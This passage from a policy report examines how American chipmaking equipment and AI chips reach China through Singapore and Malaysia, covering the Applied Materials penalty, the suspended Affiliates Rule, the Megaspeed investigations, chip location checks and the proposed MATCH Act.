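| Malaysia | under $1.7 billion | $3.4 billion |
| United States | about $3 billion | about $2 billion |

Shipments from Southeast Asia rose by about $2.5 billion while direct American shipments fell by about $1 billion, so the Asian plants more than made up for the American decline. The growth began earlier, as the European Commission's study of backfilling found for Singapore.

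Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, told Nikkei Asia that American toolmakers were expanding in the region mainly to serve customers outside the United States. Lam is building in Malaysia because its American plants can't meet demand. Singapore makes one in five pieces of the world's semiconductor equipment, according to The Business Times' *Chips still king of Singapore exports amid non-tech upswing in Asia* (2026). If its share by value is the same, Singapore's output would be worth about $27 billion of the $136 billion world market. That is almost five times what China imported from Singapore in 2025, so most of the output probably goes elsewhere. Industry sources told CSIS that avoiding export controls was also part of the region's attraction.

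A toolmaker can usually sell an etcher without a licence to an unlisted Chinese fab that makes only older chips, whether the etcher comes from California or Malaysia. Before December 2024, it could often sell a foreign-built machine even to a listed company without a licence, as long as the machine's controlled American parts stayed below the 25 percent threshold and the fab didn't make advanced chips. The December 2024 rules closed much of that route. They extended controls to machines from production hubs such as Malaysia, South Korea and Israel, including those built by subsidiaries of American, Japanese and Dutch companies, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP.

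The new rules did not restrict most sales to older, unlisted fabs. Malaysia's exports to China then doubled in the first full year. The increase is consistent with legal demand from those fabs, but also with diversion through them.

The three big American toolmakers had nearly $19 billion in revenue from China in fiscal 2025, while Chinese customs recorded roughly $11 billion of equipment from the United States, Singapore and Malaysia combined. The gap isn't evidence of smuggling, because the companies' revenue includes services, they have plants in other countries, and their fiscal years don't match the calendar year.

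### Patterns of diversion

The simplest way around an entity-based control is to buy through a company that isn't on the list. That company may be a subsidiary or sister of the restricted fab, or a front company posing as the real customer. The House Select Committee describes an investment company, owned by the Shenzhen city government's asset agency, that owns the chipmakers PXW, SwaySure and Pengxinxu. BIS listed PXW in December 2022 but the other two only in December 2024. In the meantime, SwaySure and Pengxinxu were both among the top Chinese customers of all five leading toolmakers. Those sales could be legal even if they were doing PXW's work.

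Front companies are harder to document. In his office's *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), Senator Pete Ricketts says China "easily bypasses" entity-based restrictions by using them, but the document gives no count of cases or machines.

A fab can also buy a machine for older chips and pass it to an advanced fab, or use it for advanced chips itself. The House Select Committee says Chinese companies "could be" diverting ASML's NXT:1980i, which both older and advanced fabs can use. Machines of this model bought before September 2024 needed no Dutch licence, so no Dutch licence conditions restrict where their owners install them.

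The second-hand market adds more steps between the toolmaker and the final user. When a chipmaker in South Korea or Taiwan closes a production line, a broker may buy the machines, refurbish them and sell them on. American machines remain subject to BIS's rules however old they are, but a broker may not know or care. The toolmaker may learn of the sale only when the new owner asks for installation or spare parts.

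Parts are easier to divert than whole machines. A distributor can order a pump for a permitted fab and send it to a restricted one. A buyer can split an order among several suppliers so that no single shipment looks like a machine. A chip industry executive told Nikkei Asia that Chinese companies were taking consumable parts from one machine to repair others. A part bought legally for an older line could therefore keep a restricted line running.

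### The Applied Materials case

In the best-documented case of illegal shipments, Applied Materials sent American ion implanters to SMIC through its own subsidiary in South Korea rather than through a front company. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* describes the shipments in detail, and the company admitted the conduct.

Applied builds implanters in Gloucester, Massachusetts. Each machine consists of several large modules, which the company used to ship straight to customers' fabs. An outer enclosure and an automated interface came separately from Singapore. SMIC, a major customer, bought 180 Applied machines of various kinds for about $1.4 billion between 2016 and 2020.

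In spring 2020, Applied expected restrictions on SMIC and began planning a "dual-build" process. Workers in Gloucester would start building the modules, then ship them half-finished to South Korea with the remaining parts. A plant there, which until then had mainly refurbished implanters, would finish and test them. On 25 September BIS told Applied that it needed a licence to send this equipment to SMIC. The next day a manager told employees to go into "hyper drive" on South Korea. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List in December.

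Applied requested licences to ship directly from Massachusetts but didn't wait for the answers. In January 2021 a manager warned that competitors were telling SMIC they could "deliver now". Applied estimated that losing all of SMIC's business would cost it more than $1 billion a year, including $112–150 million from implanters. SMIC wanted the machines urgently because a shortage of implanters was holding up the expansion of one of its fabs.

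Applied Materials made 54 shipments through South Korea between March 2021 and June 2022, worth about $118 million. It attempted two more worth $7.8 million. TrendForce, a market research firm, repeats a Reuters report of 56 illegal shipments, but that total includes the two attempts.

Applied's trade compliance group believed that the Korean work made the implanters foreign products. It used a checklist to judge whether the work had "substantially transformed" them, and gave a lot of weight to hours of labour. If a shipment passed, staff overrode the automatic block in the company's compliance system.

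This test comes from customs law and is not in the export regulations. BIS concluded that the implanters were still American because production had begun in Massachusetts and nearly all the parts had come from there. The 25 percent threshold covers only foreign-made items, so it did not apply. Some modules had only been stored in South Korea, with no work done on them there.

The shipments of enclosures and interfaces from Singapore were legal because Applied had the parts made in Asia and they fell outside BIS's jurisdiction. If Applied had built whole implanters in South Korea with mostly non-American parts, those sales might also have been legal at the time. But that would have required a new supply chain, whereas the dual-build process mostly moved the last stages of assembly.

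BIS didn't explain in its order how investigators first learned of the shipments. Federal prosecutors in Massachusetts subpoenaed Applied in August 2022, a month after the last attempted shipment. The company disclosed this in a financial filing that October, but the investigation got little attention until Reuters reported on it in November 2023, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DOJ Probing Applied Materials' Exports to China, Company Says* (2023). More subpoenas followed until at least May 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *US continues to investigate Applied Materials for doing business with Chinese entities*.

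In February 2026 Applied agreed to pay $252.5 million, twice the value of the goods. BIS (2026) said this was the legal maximum and its second-highest penalty ever, and that the responsible compliance staff and executives had left the company. Applied must also complete two audits of its exports to China. BIS imposed a three-year export ban on Applied but suspended it, provided the company pays and submits the audits on time. According to TrendForce, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their own investigations without action. They may have done so because prosecutors would have had to prove that Applied broke the law wilfully, and BIS itself described the legal theory as a misunderstanding.

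The fine was about 1 percent of Applied's revenue for fiscal 2022. If a company earns a profit of half the sale price on an illegal shipment and pays twice the price if caught, breaking the rule is profitable on average when the government catches fewer than one shipment in four. This calculation leaves out criminal charges and an export ban, which would be far more serious for a company that earned about 90 percent of its revenue abroad. The settlement doesn't require anyone to recover the implanters, so SMIC can presumably keep using them.

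### The Affiliates Rule

BIS had listed SMIC's main subsidiaries by name, so Applied knew they were restricted. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 covered firms that BIS hadn't named but that were at least 50 percent owned by listed companies.

Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions risks, explains how the rule counts ownership. If one listed company owns 35 percent of Company C and another owns 15 percent, the rule covers C because their stakes add up to 50 percent. If C owns half of Company D, the rule covers D too, even though the listed companies' indirect stake in D is only 25 percent. An exporter who knows that a listed company owns part of a buyer, but can't find out how much, must get a licence before shipping.

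The rule applies only to companies below a listed one in the ownership chain. PXW's listing wouldn't have extended the rule to SwaySure, because the two have a common owner and neither owns the other. To reach SwaySure this way, BIS would have had to list that owner. A listed company could also reduce its stake to 49 percent and keep control by other means. BIS treats a large minority stake as a warning sign but doesn't automatically require a licence. The House Select Committee wants a threshold lower than 50 percent for chip companies.

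BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule on 10 November 2025 after a trade deal between the American and Chinese presidents. In return, China suspended the restrictions on rare earths and magnets it had announced on 9 October, as Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* describes. BIS's suspension applies to affiliates of listed companies everywhere, not just in China, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of New Affiliates Rule*.

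The Affiliates Rule was due to return automatically in November 2026, but days beforehand BIS extended its suspension through 10 January 2027. The rule will come back into force after that date unless BIS acts again. Ma (2026) reports in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* that China extended the suspension of several of its own trade measures by two months.

Even during the suspension, an exporter can't knowingly sell to a front or shell company acting for a listed one. But an exporter no longer needs a licence just because a listed company owns the buyer, so the government may have to prove what the exporter knew. Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, advised companies to use the time to fill gaps in what they know about their customers' owners. Some probably did, but the rest have a reason to wait, because both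 governments treat the rule as something to trade in negotiations.

### What checking takes

American officials can inspect a buyer's premises abroad, but in China they need the government's cooperation. An inspection also shows only where a machine is on that day. The House Select Committee therefore wants toolmakers to do more of the checking. It proposes that they sell only to final users, notify BIS of the machines they export, and fit suitable ones with location trackers. It also wants rewards for whistleblowers, including people inside China. Rewards could work well for large machines, because moving and installing one involves many people.

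Customs data can reveal some suspicious trade. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The same comparison should work for equipment mislabelled in transit. But it wouldn't have exposed Applied's shipments if both countries had recorded them accurately, because the violation depended on the machines' legal origin and the missing licence. Trade totals also don't show which fab receives a machine.

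Host governments can open crates and demand company records only if they have a legal basis and a reason to act. Applied's shipments broke American law, but South Korean customs officers had no obvious reason to stop them. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that Malaysia has required permits for onward shipments of American AI chips since 2025. But CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Malaysia was asking the United States for importers' names because it lacked proper customer records. Records should be less of a problem for new chipmaking machines, since a few large toolmakers sell most of them. Singapore and Malaysia want to keep those toolmakers' factories, though, so they may be reluctant to impose heavy checks.

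BIS has limited capacity. The House Select Committee wants Congress to give it more enforcement staff, analysts and lawyers, make hiring easier and modernise its computer systems. Applied alone has filed more than 1,100 licence applications with BIS, and its case took three and a half years from the first known subpoena to the settlement, even though the company's own emails documented the plan. Slow licensing also contributed to the violation, because Applied feared losing SMIC to competitors while it waited for licences.

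### Hiding a machine and hiding a chip

In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 72 servers with AI chips, which had been falsely declared as "computer components" (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). A smuggled chip can work in an ordinary data centre without its maker knowing. An immersion lithography machine would be much harder to smuggle because it travels in many crates and needs specialists to assemble and calibrate it in a clean room. Its owner will also eventually have to order a new laser, and that order can reveal where the machine is.

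One diverted machine matters far more than one smuggled chip. Suppose an immersion machine exposes 200 wafers an hour, running around the clock for 300 days a year, and an advanced wafer needs 60 such exposures. The machine could then support 24,000 wafers a year. At 20 working AI chips per wafer, that is 480,000 chips, provided the fab has all the other machines it needs. A control could remain useful even if smugglers got thousands of chips through, but a few dozen diverted lithography machines could seriously weaken it.

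Other chipmaking equipment is easier to hide than lithography machines. Some inspection tools, for example, are much smaller. Chinese toolmakers also have engineers who can install and repair etching and deposition machines, so a fab may not need to contact the original maker.

A fab may not need to hide the machine. If it buys an immersion machine for 28 nm chips and uses it for some 7 nm layers in the same building, a location tracker will show nothing unusual. An inspector would have to look at the wafers or the machine's production records to detect this.

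## How restricted AI chips pass through Singapore and Malaysia

AI chips usually travel inside servers, and a server with eight of them fits on a pallet. The best-documented smuggling cases involve companies in Singapore that bought servers and sent them on to Malaysia. Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them by renting computing power from data centres in Malaysia.

### Why Singapore and Malaysia

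Singapore is one of the world's busiest ports, and multinational companies often register a regional office there to handle orders and payments. A large order for servers bound for another country therefore attracts little attention. Singapore controls goods on the multilateral lists, but the American limits on AI chips are unilateral. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), says the country does not enforce such controls. However, the ministry expects companies to take them into account and does not condone using fraud to evade them.

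The Malaysian state of Johor lies just across a narrow strait from Singapore and has much more land. When Singapore paused approvals for new data centres from 2019 to 2022, many developers built in Johor instead. Approved data centre investment in Malaysia was RM1.25 billion in 2021, or 0.4 percent of all approved investment. In the first half of 2026 alone, it was RM95.8 billion, or 43.9 percent, according to Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. Importers of AI chips need no Malaysian licence, and data centres do not have to disclose who uses them.

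Much of the early suspicion of Singapore came from Nvidia's accounts. The company billed about 18 percent of its revenue in the year to January 2025 to customers in Singapore, far more than a country of six million people could use. But most of the goods billed there were delivered elsewhere. A Singaporean minister told parliament in February 2025 that products physically delivered to the country made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports.

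The billing figure is also a poor guide to smuggling. In the cases that have reached court, the buyers got their chips inside servers from companies such as Dell and Super Micro. Nvidia would normally record the chip sales in the country where it billed the server maker, so they may not appear in its Singapore figure.

### What was legal, and when

A buyer can get chips by lying about who will use them. For example, a company in Singapore might tell Dell that it will run the servers itself and then pass them to someone else.

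A buyer can also take delivery legally and re-export the chips later. Until November 2026, exporters generally needed no American licence to send AI chips to a company in Singapore or Malaysia, unless its headquarters were in China. Sending the most advanced chips on to China has required a licence since October 2022. A year later, BIS extended the requirement to models that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the first limits. But by December 2026 the United States was allowing Nvidia's H200 chips into China case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Smuggling an H200 into China without a licence is still illegal.

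Renting lets Chinese customers use chips over the internet while the hardware stays in Johor. American rules covered where chips were sent but not who used them remotely, so this was generally legal until BIS's November 2026 rule on data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. Nvidia had set its own limit. Teoh reports that it requires its cloud partners to supply some information about their customers and to keep Chinese business to at most 49 percent of their services.

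| | American law | Singaporean law | Malaysian law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the end user | Illegal | Illegal, as fraud | False information to customs is an offence |
| Sending chips on to China | Illegal without a licence since October 2022 for the most advanced chips | No offence in itself, but false declarations are | Illegal without a permit since July 2025 |
| Renting chips in a data centre to Chinese customers | Generally legal until November 2026 | Legal | Legal |

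Renting chips abroad is often nearly as good as owning them for a Chinese AI developer, which can train a model in Johor and download the result. Smuggled chips are more useful to a customer that can't let its data leave China, such as the army, or one that expects the United States to cut off access to rented chips.

### The charges over 917 servers

Because Singapore doesn't enforce American controls, its prosecutors have charged people with deceiving the companies that sold the servers. They allege that between November 2023 and February 2025, executives of the Aperia Group told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user. A separate company, Luxuriate Your Life, allegedly told Super Micro that it would keep its servers and lease them out. Chua (2026) reports in *Nvidia chips case* that preliminary police investigations found that Dell and Super Micro servers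 had gone on to Malaysia. Police also barred the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts.

On 13 November 2026 police charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe. Shi was a director of Superphi and the chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. The two companies together acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026). Shi faces one charge for each transaction. Police allege that Shi had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud. If each server held eight AI chips, the total would be about 7,300.

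By then, Singapore had charged five people and six companies, but not Megaspeed, the company at the centre of that month's news.

Singapore's approach depends on somebody having lied. If a supplier never asks who will use a server, or the buyer is open about reselling it, there may be nothing to prosecute. American rules that make exporters ask about end users therefore help Singaporean prosecutors, since a false answer can be a crime in Singapore.

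### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based cloud company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out computing power. It has reportedly acquired $4.6–4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware since 2023, including more than 136,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. The figures, from EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026), count purchases, not smuggled chips. Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, installs its own servers in rented data centre space.

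American and Singaporean officials investigated the company separately. The US Commerce Department says its investigation began in 2024, after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity. Singapore's police and customs began theirs in February 2025, after an anonymous tip about servers going to Malaysia. They suspected false declarations about server purchases.

In May 2025 American investigators asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says it first learned of the American interest on 24 June, when BIS made a voluntary check at Megaspeed. Singaporean police interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, that day and impounded her passport.

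The police knew that servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, but not whether they had then gone somewhere else, contrary to what the buyers had declared. Finding out required records from the countries at both ends of the route. Super Micro, an American server maker, gave the police limited cooperation. In July 2025, Singapore asked the American authorities for help. It repeated the request several times from September, but says it received little information or assistance.

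*Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the FBI did not respond to questions about this and that the Justice Department referred to an earlier press statement. One possible explanation is that American prosecutors were preparing a case against Super Micro's co-founder, whom they charged in March 2026, and didn't want to risk their evidence. Even so, Singapore was trying to find out where the servers went, which the United States also wanted to know.

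In February 2026 Singapore's police concluded that they had too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed declaration offences. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly supplying inaccurate information about her role and barred her from returning. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, but none of the six has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

The case became a political issue in November 2026, and Congress began to look much harder at Chinese access to chips. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that three chip measures gained momentum as a result.

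Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that it has systems for complying with export controls. It has hired an American law firm to review those systems (Cheong, 2026, *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*). The firm will also lead a "comprehensive census" of the company's GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A count that matched serial numbers to purchase records would be good evidence that the chips were still there. It would be more convincing if someone other than Megaspeed chose the auditors.

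The Commerce Department had added Megaspeed and six affiliates to the Entity List by 25 November, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Shilov, 2026). Nvidia had stopped selling to the company about 17 months earlier, so the listing probably came too late to prevent many purchases.

The most serious allegations came on 8 December, when US prosecutors announced charges against a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao. In *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), the US Department of Justice alleges that Shao financed the purchase of Nvidia servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated the servers' shipment to China. Shao allegedly worked with Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, and a former sales manager to divert servers worth more than $2.5 billion, according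 to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). That sum covers the whole alleged scheme, and Megaspeed's part may be smaller.

Prosecutors also allege that the group set up replica servers to deceive American inspectors after the real ones had left for China, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). They say that one of Shao's companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems. If both allegations are true, the case is much better evidence of military use than most chip smuggling cases.

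Liaw has pleaded not guilty, while Shao and the sales manager are fugitives. A former Super Micro contractor pleaded guilty in October to taking part in the wider scheme. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed or Super Micro. Super Micro blames "three rogue individuals" and says it stopped dealing with Megaspeed in February 2025. No court has yet found that Megaspeed's chips went to China.

### Malaysia's inquiry and its permit rule

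Malaysia was slower than Singapore to open an inquiry. On 10 November its trade minister, Johari Ghani, said Speedmatrix was not under investigation because Malaysia had no credible evidence against it and no formal request from abroad. Three days later the ministry said it was checking with customs whether Speedmatrix's chips had left the country, as AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026) reports. It also said it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix, and that its visits to data centres where Speedmatrix rents space were routine. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day there was no indication of Megaspeed moving chips out through Malaysia.

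Malaysia has a stronger law than Singapore for stopping these shipments. Since July 2025, anyone who exports, re-exports, tranships or transits high-performance American AI chips has needed a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010 (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia checks AI chip re-exports, denies clearing Megaspeed*). Malaysian customs officers can therefore stop a shipment for breaking Malaysian law, without having to enforce an American rule. They sometimes do, as in June 2026, when 72 servers were seized at Kuala Lumpur's airport.

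But the rule covers only chips leaving the country. Without import permits, the government has no complete list of the chips that came in, so it can't easily tell which are missing. In December 2026 it was still asking the United States for importers' names. An import register would cost little compared with the value of the chips, and inspectors could check each data centre against it.

Malaysia also made a broader promise in a trade agreement it signed with the United States in October 2025. It agreed to align with American unilateral export controls and to keep its companies from undermining them. On paper this goes much further than anything Singapore has accepted, but its present force is doubtful. The agreement offered Malaysia relief from American tariffs, and in February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs on which the bargain largely rested. The permit rule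 doesn't depend on the agreement, because it came earlier and rests on the 2010 act.

### How many chips get through

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. The available estimates use different methods, and converting dollars to chips adds more error. Megaspeed's reported purchases work out to roughly $35,000 per GPU, including the rest of the server. The table uses that price where a source gives only a dollar value.

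| Evidence | Amount | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese customs data show more server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25 than Malaysia recorded as exports | $3.2 billion gap | 90,000 |
| American indictment over Super Micro servers | More than $2.5 billion | 70,000 |
| Singapore's charges over 917 servers | 917 servers | 7,300, at eight per server |

These figures may overlap, so they can't simply be added up. Only the customs gap, which Juniewicz identified, doesn't depend on investigators having caught someone. The gap could overstate smuggling, because two countries' trade records can disagree for innocent reasons (Malaysia might record a shipment under the port where it stops first, for example) and some of the servers may not have contained restricted chips. It also misses anything that smugglers declared as a different product on arrival in China or sent through another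 country.

Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Smuggling is a nuisance at the low end of that range, but at the high end it supplies several of the largest AI data centres.

Chinese companies could be getting even more computing power by renting it than through smuggled chips. Teoh reports industry estimates that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. An advanced GPU uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so 0.7 gigawatts could run about 500,000 of them. The true number is probably well below this, because many of these data centres also run ordinary websites and business software. But even a fifth of that number,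 100,000 chips, would be close to the estimate based on the customs gap, and using them was generally legal until November 2026. Stopping all smuggling but still allowing renting might therefore have changed less than policymakers hoped.

### What cooperation is worth to Singapore and Malaysia

Both governments present their countries as honest trading hubs. Tan See Leng, then Singapore's second trade minister, told parliament that keeping access to leading-edge technology was in the national interest. Singapore uses few of the chips billed there, so losing some Chinese customers would hurt it far less than losing its reputation. Singapore also wants to run its own investigations, and its Ministry of Home Affairs stresses that no foreign government asked for the one into Megaspeed.

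Malaysia has more to lose. Its data centres will have to replace perhaps half of their demand if it shuts out Chinese customers, and the United States may restrict the chips they need if it doesn't. Investors were already worried in November 2026. YTL Power, whose group is an Nvidia partner, lost RM5.5 billion, or an eighth of its market value, in the first week of the scandal. Bankers told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for planned data centres had stalled, and that they expected delays of up to six months while lenders waited for clarity from Washington.

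The United States could offer to reduce that uncertainty in exchange for cooperation. BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to both countries, so it could promise quick approval to data centres that keep an inventory, identify their customers and admit inspectors. It made a similar bargain with the Netherlands and Japan when it exempted them from its equipment rules. A Malaysian data centre has little reason to turn away a Chinese customer if it gets the same treatment whether or not it cooperates.

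Sharing information would also help, and it costs less than providing chips. Singapore needs American records to prove that a buyer lied, while the United States needs Singapore's police to interview people and seize documents. Malaysia needs to know who imported what. Singapore's digital minister discussed the Megaspeed case with the US deputy secretary of state in mid-November, and they agreed to keep talking. According to Garekar, neither side disclosed next steps.

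Remote access is a harder problem than smuggling because the two governments don't necessarily share the American aim. Smuggling involves fraud, which the government of any trading hub wants to punish, but Malaysia built its data centres to rent out computers. American negotiators can probably get help against smugglers by sharing evidence, but stopping the rentals is likely to require better access to chips or enough non-Chinese customers to fill the data centres.

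### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, an American bill first introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to make diversion easier to detect. Congress's annual defence bill included language from it in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026).

A House committee's March 2026 version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism could be software, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the approved site, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The department would also have a year to write a rule requiring that BIS be told, after a reasonable time for repairs, about any chip whose location the mechanism fails to confirm.

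One such mechanism measures how long a chip takes to respond to a signal. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the response arrives within 5 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 1,000 km, so the chip is within 500 km of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a response from a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

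A smuggler can delay a chip's response but can't make it arrive faster than light allows, so a distant chip can't appear to be nearby. But if someone extracted the secret key, another device in Johor could respond for a chip in China. A slow network can also make a chip that is where it should be look too far away, and a chip that is switched off or disconnected can't respond at all. Inspectors would therefore have to follow up on missing responses, which could be a lot of work if many had innocent causes.

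Whether Nvidia could do this soon is disputed. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could implement the safeguards. They put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could show which country the chips are in. This suggests location checks are technically feasible, though a tool that customers choose to use doesn't have to withstand tampering.

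Rehman, who acknowledges having no legal training, makes two criticisms that are easy to check against the text. The first is that audits only have to be "periodic", so a company could learn when they were coming and prepare. The alleged replica servers in the Super Micro case illustrate this risk and are a reason for inspectors to test each machine rather than just look at it. The second is that the deadlines are long. The basic requirement has a one-year deadline, up from 180 days in the 2025 version. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years, with two for a study and up to two more for a rule, and the department could decide not to require them.

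Location checks would work best against re-export, because they could reveal that a chip had left Malaysia. They would not stop a customer in Beijing from remotely using a chip that stays in Johor. The defence bill would separately direct the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access to AI chips, according to Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld. BIS's November rule already covers some remote access, but a requirement in law would be harder for an administration to suspend in a trade deal with China, the way BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule.

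## Forcing allies to match American rules

The United States has so far relied mostly on persuasion to keep Dutch and Japanese equipment controls close to its own. The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to adopt controls as strict as the American ones, and BIS would then have to apply American rules to companies in any country that hadn't. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the act in the House on 2 April 2026, and Senator Pete Ricketts introduced a Senate version on 13 April. Both bills had cosponsors from both parties. Congress has since narrowed the act, but the April bills set out its basic mechanism.

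### The 150-day clock

The timetable in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) starts on the day the bill becomes law. The dates below assume that the president signs it on 31 December 2026.

| Day | Date | What BIS and the State Department must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 December 2026 | Start talks with allies |
| 60 | 1 March 2027 | Give Congress a list of the equipment and factories that the act covers |
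| 90 | 31 March 2027 | Brief Congress on the talks, possible incentives and which countries are holding out |
| 150 | 30 May 2027 | Tighten the rules on American-made equipment, and either certify that all allies have matched them or list those that haven't |
| 240 | 28 August 2027 | Make that decision at the latest, if they have used the one extension |
| 5 years | 31 December 2031 | Nothing further, because the act expires |

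For each country on the list of holdouts, the agencies must then write regulations that apply American law to equipment shipped from there. The bill gives no separate date for these regulations, so a reluctant administration could meet the 150-day deadline and still delay the regulations. If the country later adopts matching controls, the agencies may lift the American ones. If it then weakens its controls, the agencies have 60 days to restore the American ones.

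The extension can last up to 90 days. The secretaries of defence and energy must agree to it, and the ally must be taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching controls. The deadlines are inconsistent, because the agencies must certify at day 180 that all the controls are in place, even if an extension gives an ally until day 240.

Even a willing Dutch government might miss the deadline. It could add machines to its national list and refuse licences to export them fairly quickly. But the bill also calls for allies to block everything going to certain Chinese factories, which the Netherlands could do only through EU sanctions. The bill allows other policies with "the same practical effect", which might let the Dutch use a very long list of items instead.

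The deadline also gives Chinese fabs five months to stockpile, or eight with the extension, whereas the Dutch gave one day's notice of new controls in 2024. The bill requires the agencies to report on their steps against stockpiling only if they use the extension. The Netherlands could refuse licences for immersion machines in the meantime, but a government that opposes the bill would have little reason to do so.

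### Which machines and factories the April bills cover

"Covered equipment" means chipmaking machines and components that no "country of concern" makes in high volume and to the standard of the world's market leader. The countries of concern include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The agencies would decide which machines meet this test, but the House bill puts some on the list itself:

- everything that already needs an American licence for any destination in China
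- all immersion DUV machines, regardless of overlay
- machines that etch and fill the vertical connections through a chip, which memory makers use to stack chips
- cryogenic etchers, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures
- cobalt deposition machines

Both bills define a chokepoint by comparing Chinese machines with foreign ones as of the day the act becomes law. If a Chinese firm caught up in 2029, its type of machine would still count as a chokepoint, and allied toolmakers would lose sales to a competitor that the control could no longer hold back.

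"Covered facilities" are factories that should not get any equipment without a licence, which the agencies would normally refuse. They can include any advanced-node fab in China, as well as factories owned by SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong or any Chinese toolmaker, or by a company with close ties to one of them. Hua Hong mainly makes older kinds of chip, so naming it extends the control well beyond advanced production. Unlike the Affiliates Rule, the bills also cover companies under common ownership.

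The rule on ties is extremely broad, covering joint ventures, research agreements and "other similar" arrangements, even if the factory is outside China. STMicroelectronics, a European chipmaker, announced in 2024 that Hua Hong would make some of its chips. Read literally, the rule might cover STMicroelectronics' own fabs in France and Italy. Congress presumably didn't intend that, but the example shows why CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* finds that the bill's breadth raises serious questions for European allies.

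The bills cover foreign machines on the legal grounds that BIS already uses, including the foreign direct product rule, and set the de minimis threshold at zero. The $60 million ASML machine in the earlier example fell below the usual 25 percent threshold, but under the House bill a single controlled American part would be enough to make it subject to American controls.

The service ban applies to machines that Chinese fabs already own. Servicing includes installation, repair, training, software updates and maintenance advice, whether in person or remote. In a covered facility, the ban applies to any machine subject to American law. For covered equipment, it extends beyond those facilities, because the bills define a countrywide control to include servicing. Under the April text, ASML would have to stop maintaining immersion machines even in Chinese-owned fabs that make nothing more advanced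 than chips for cars. Experts disagree about how quickly fabs would have problems without servicing.

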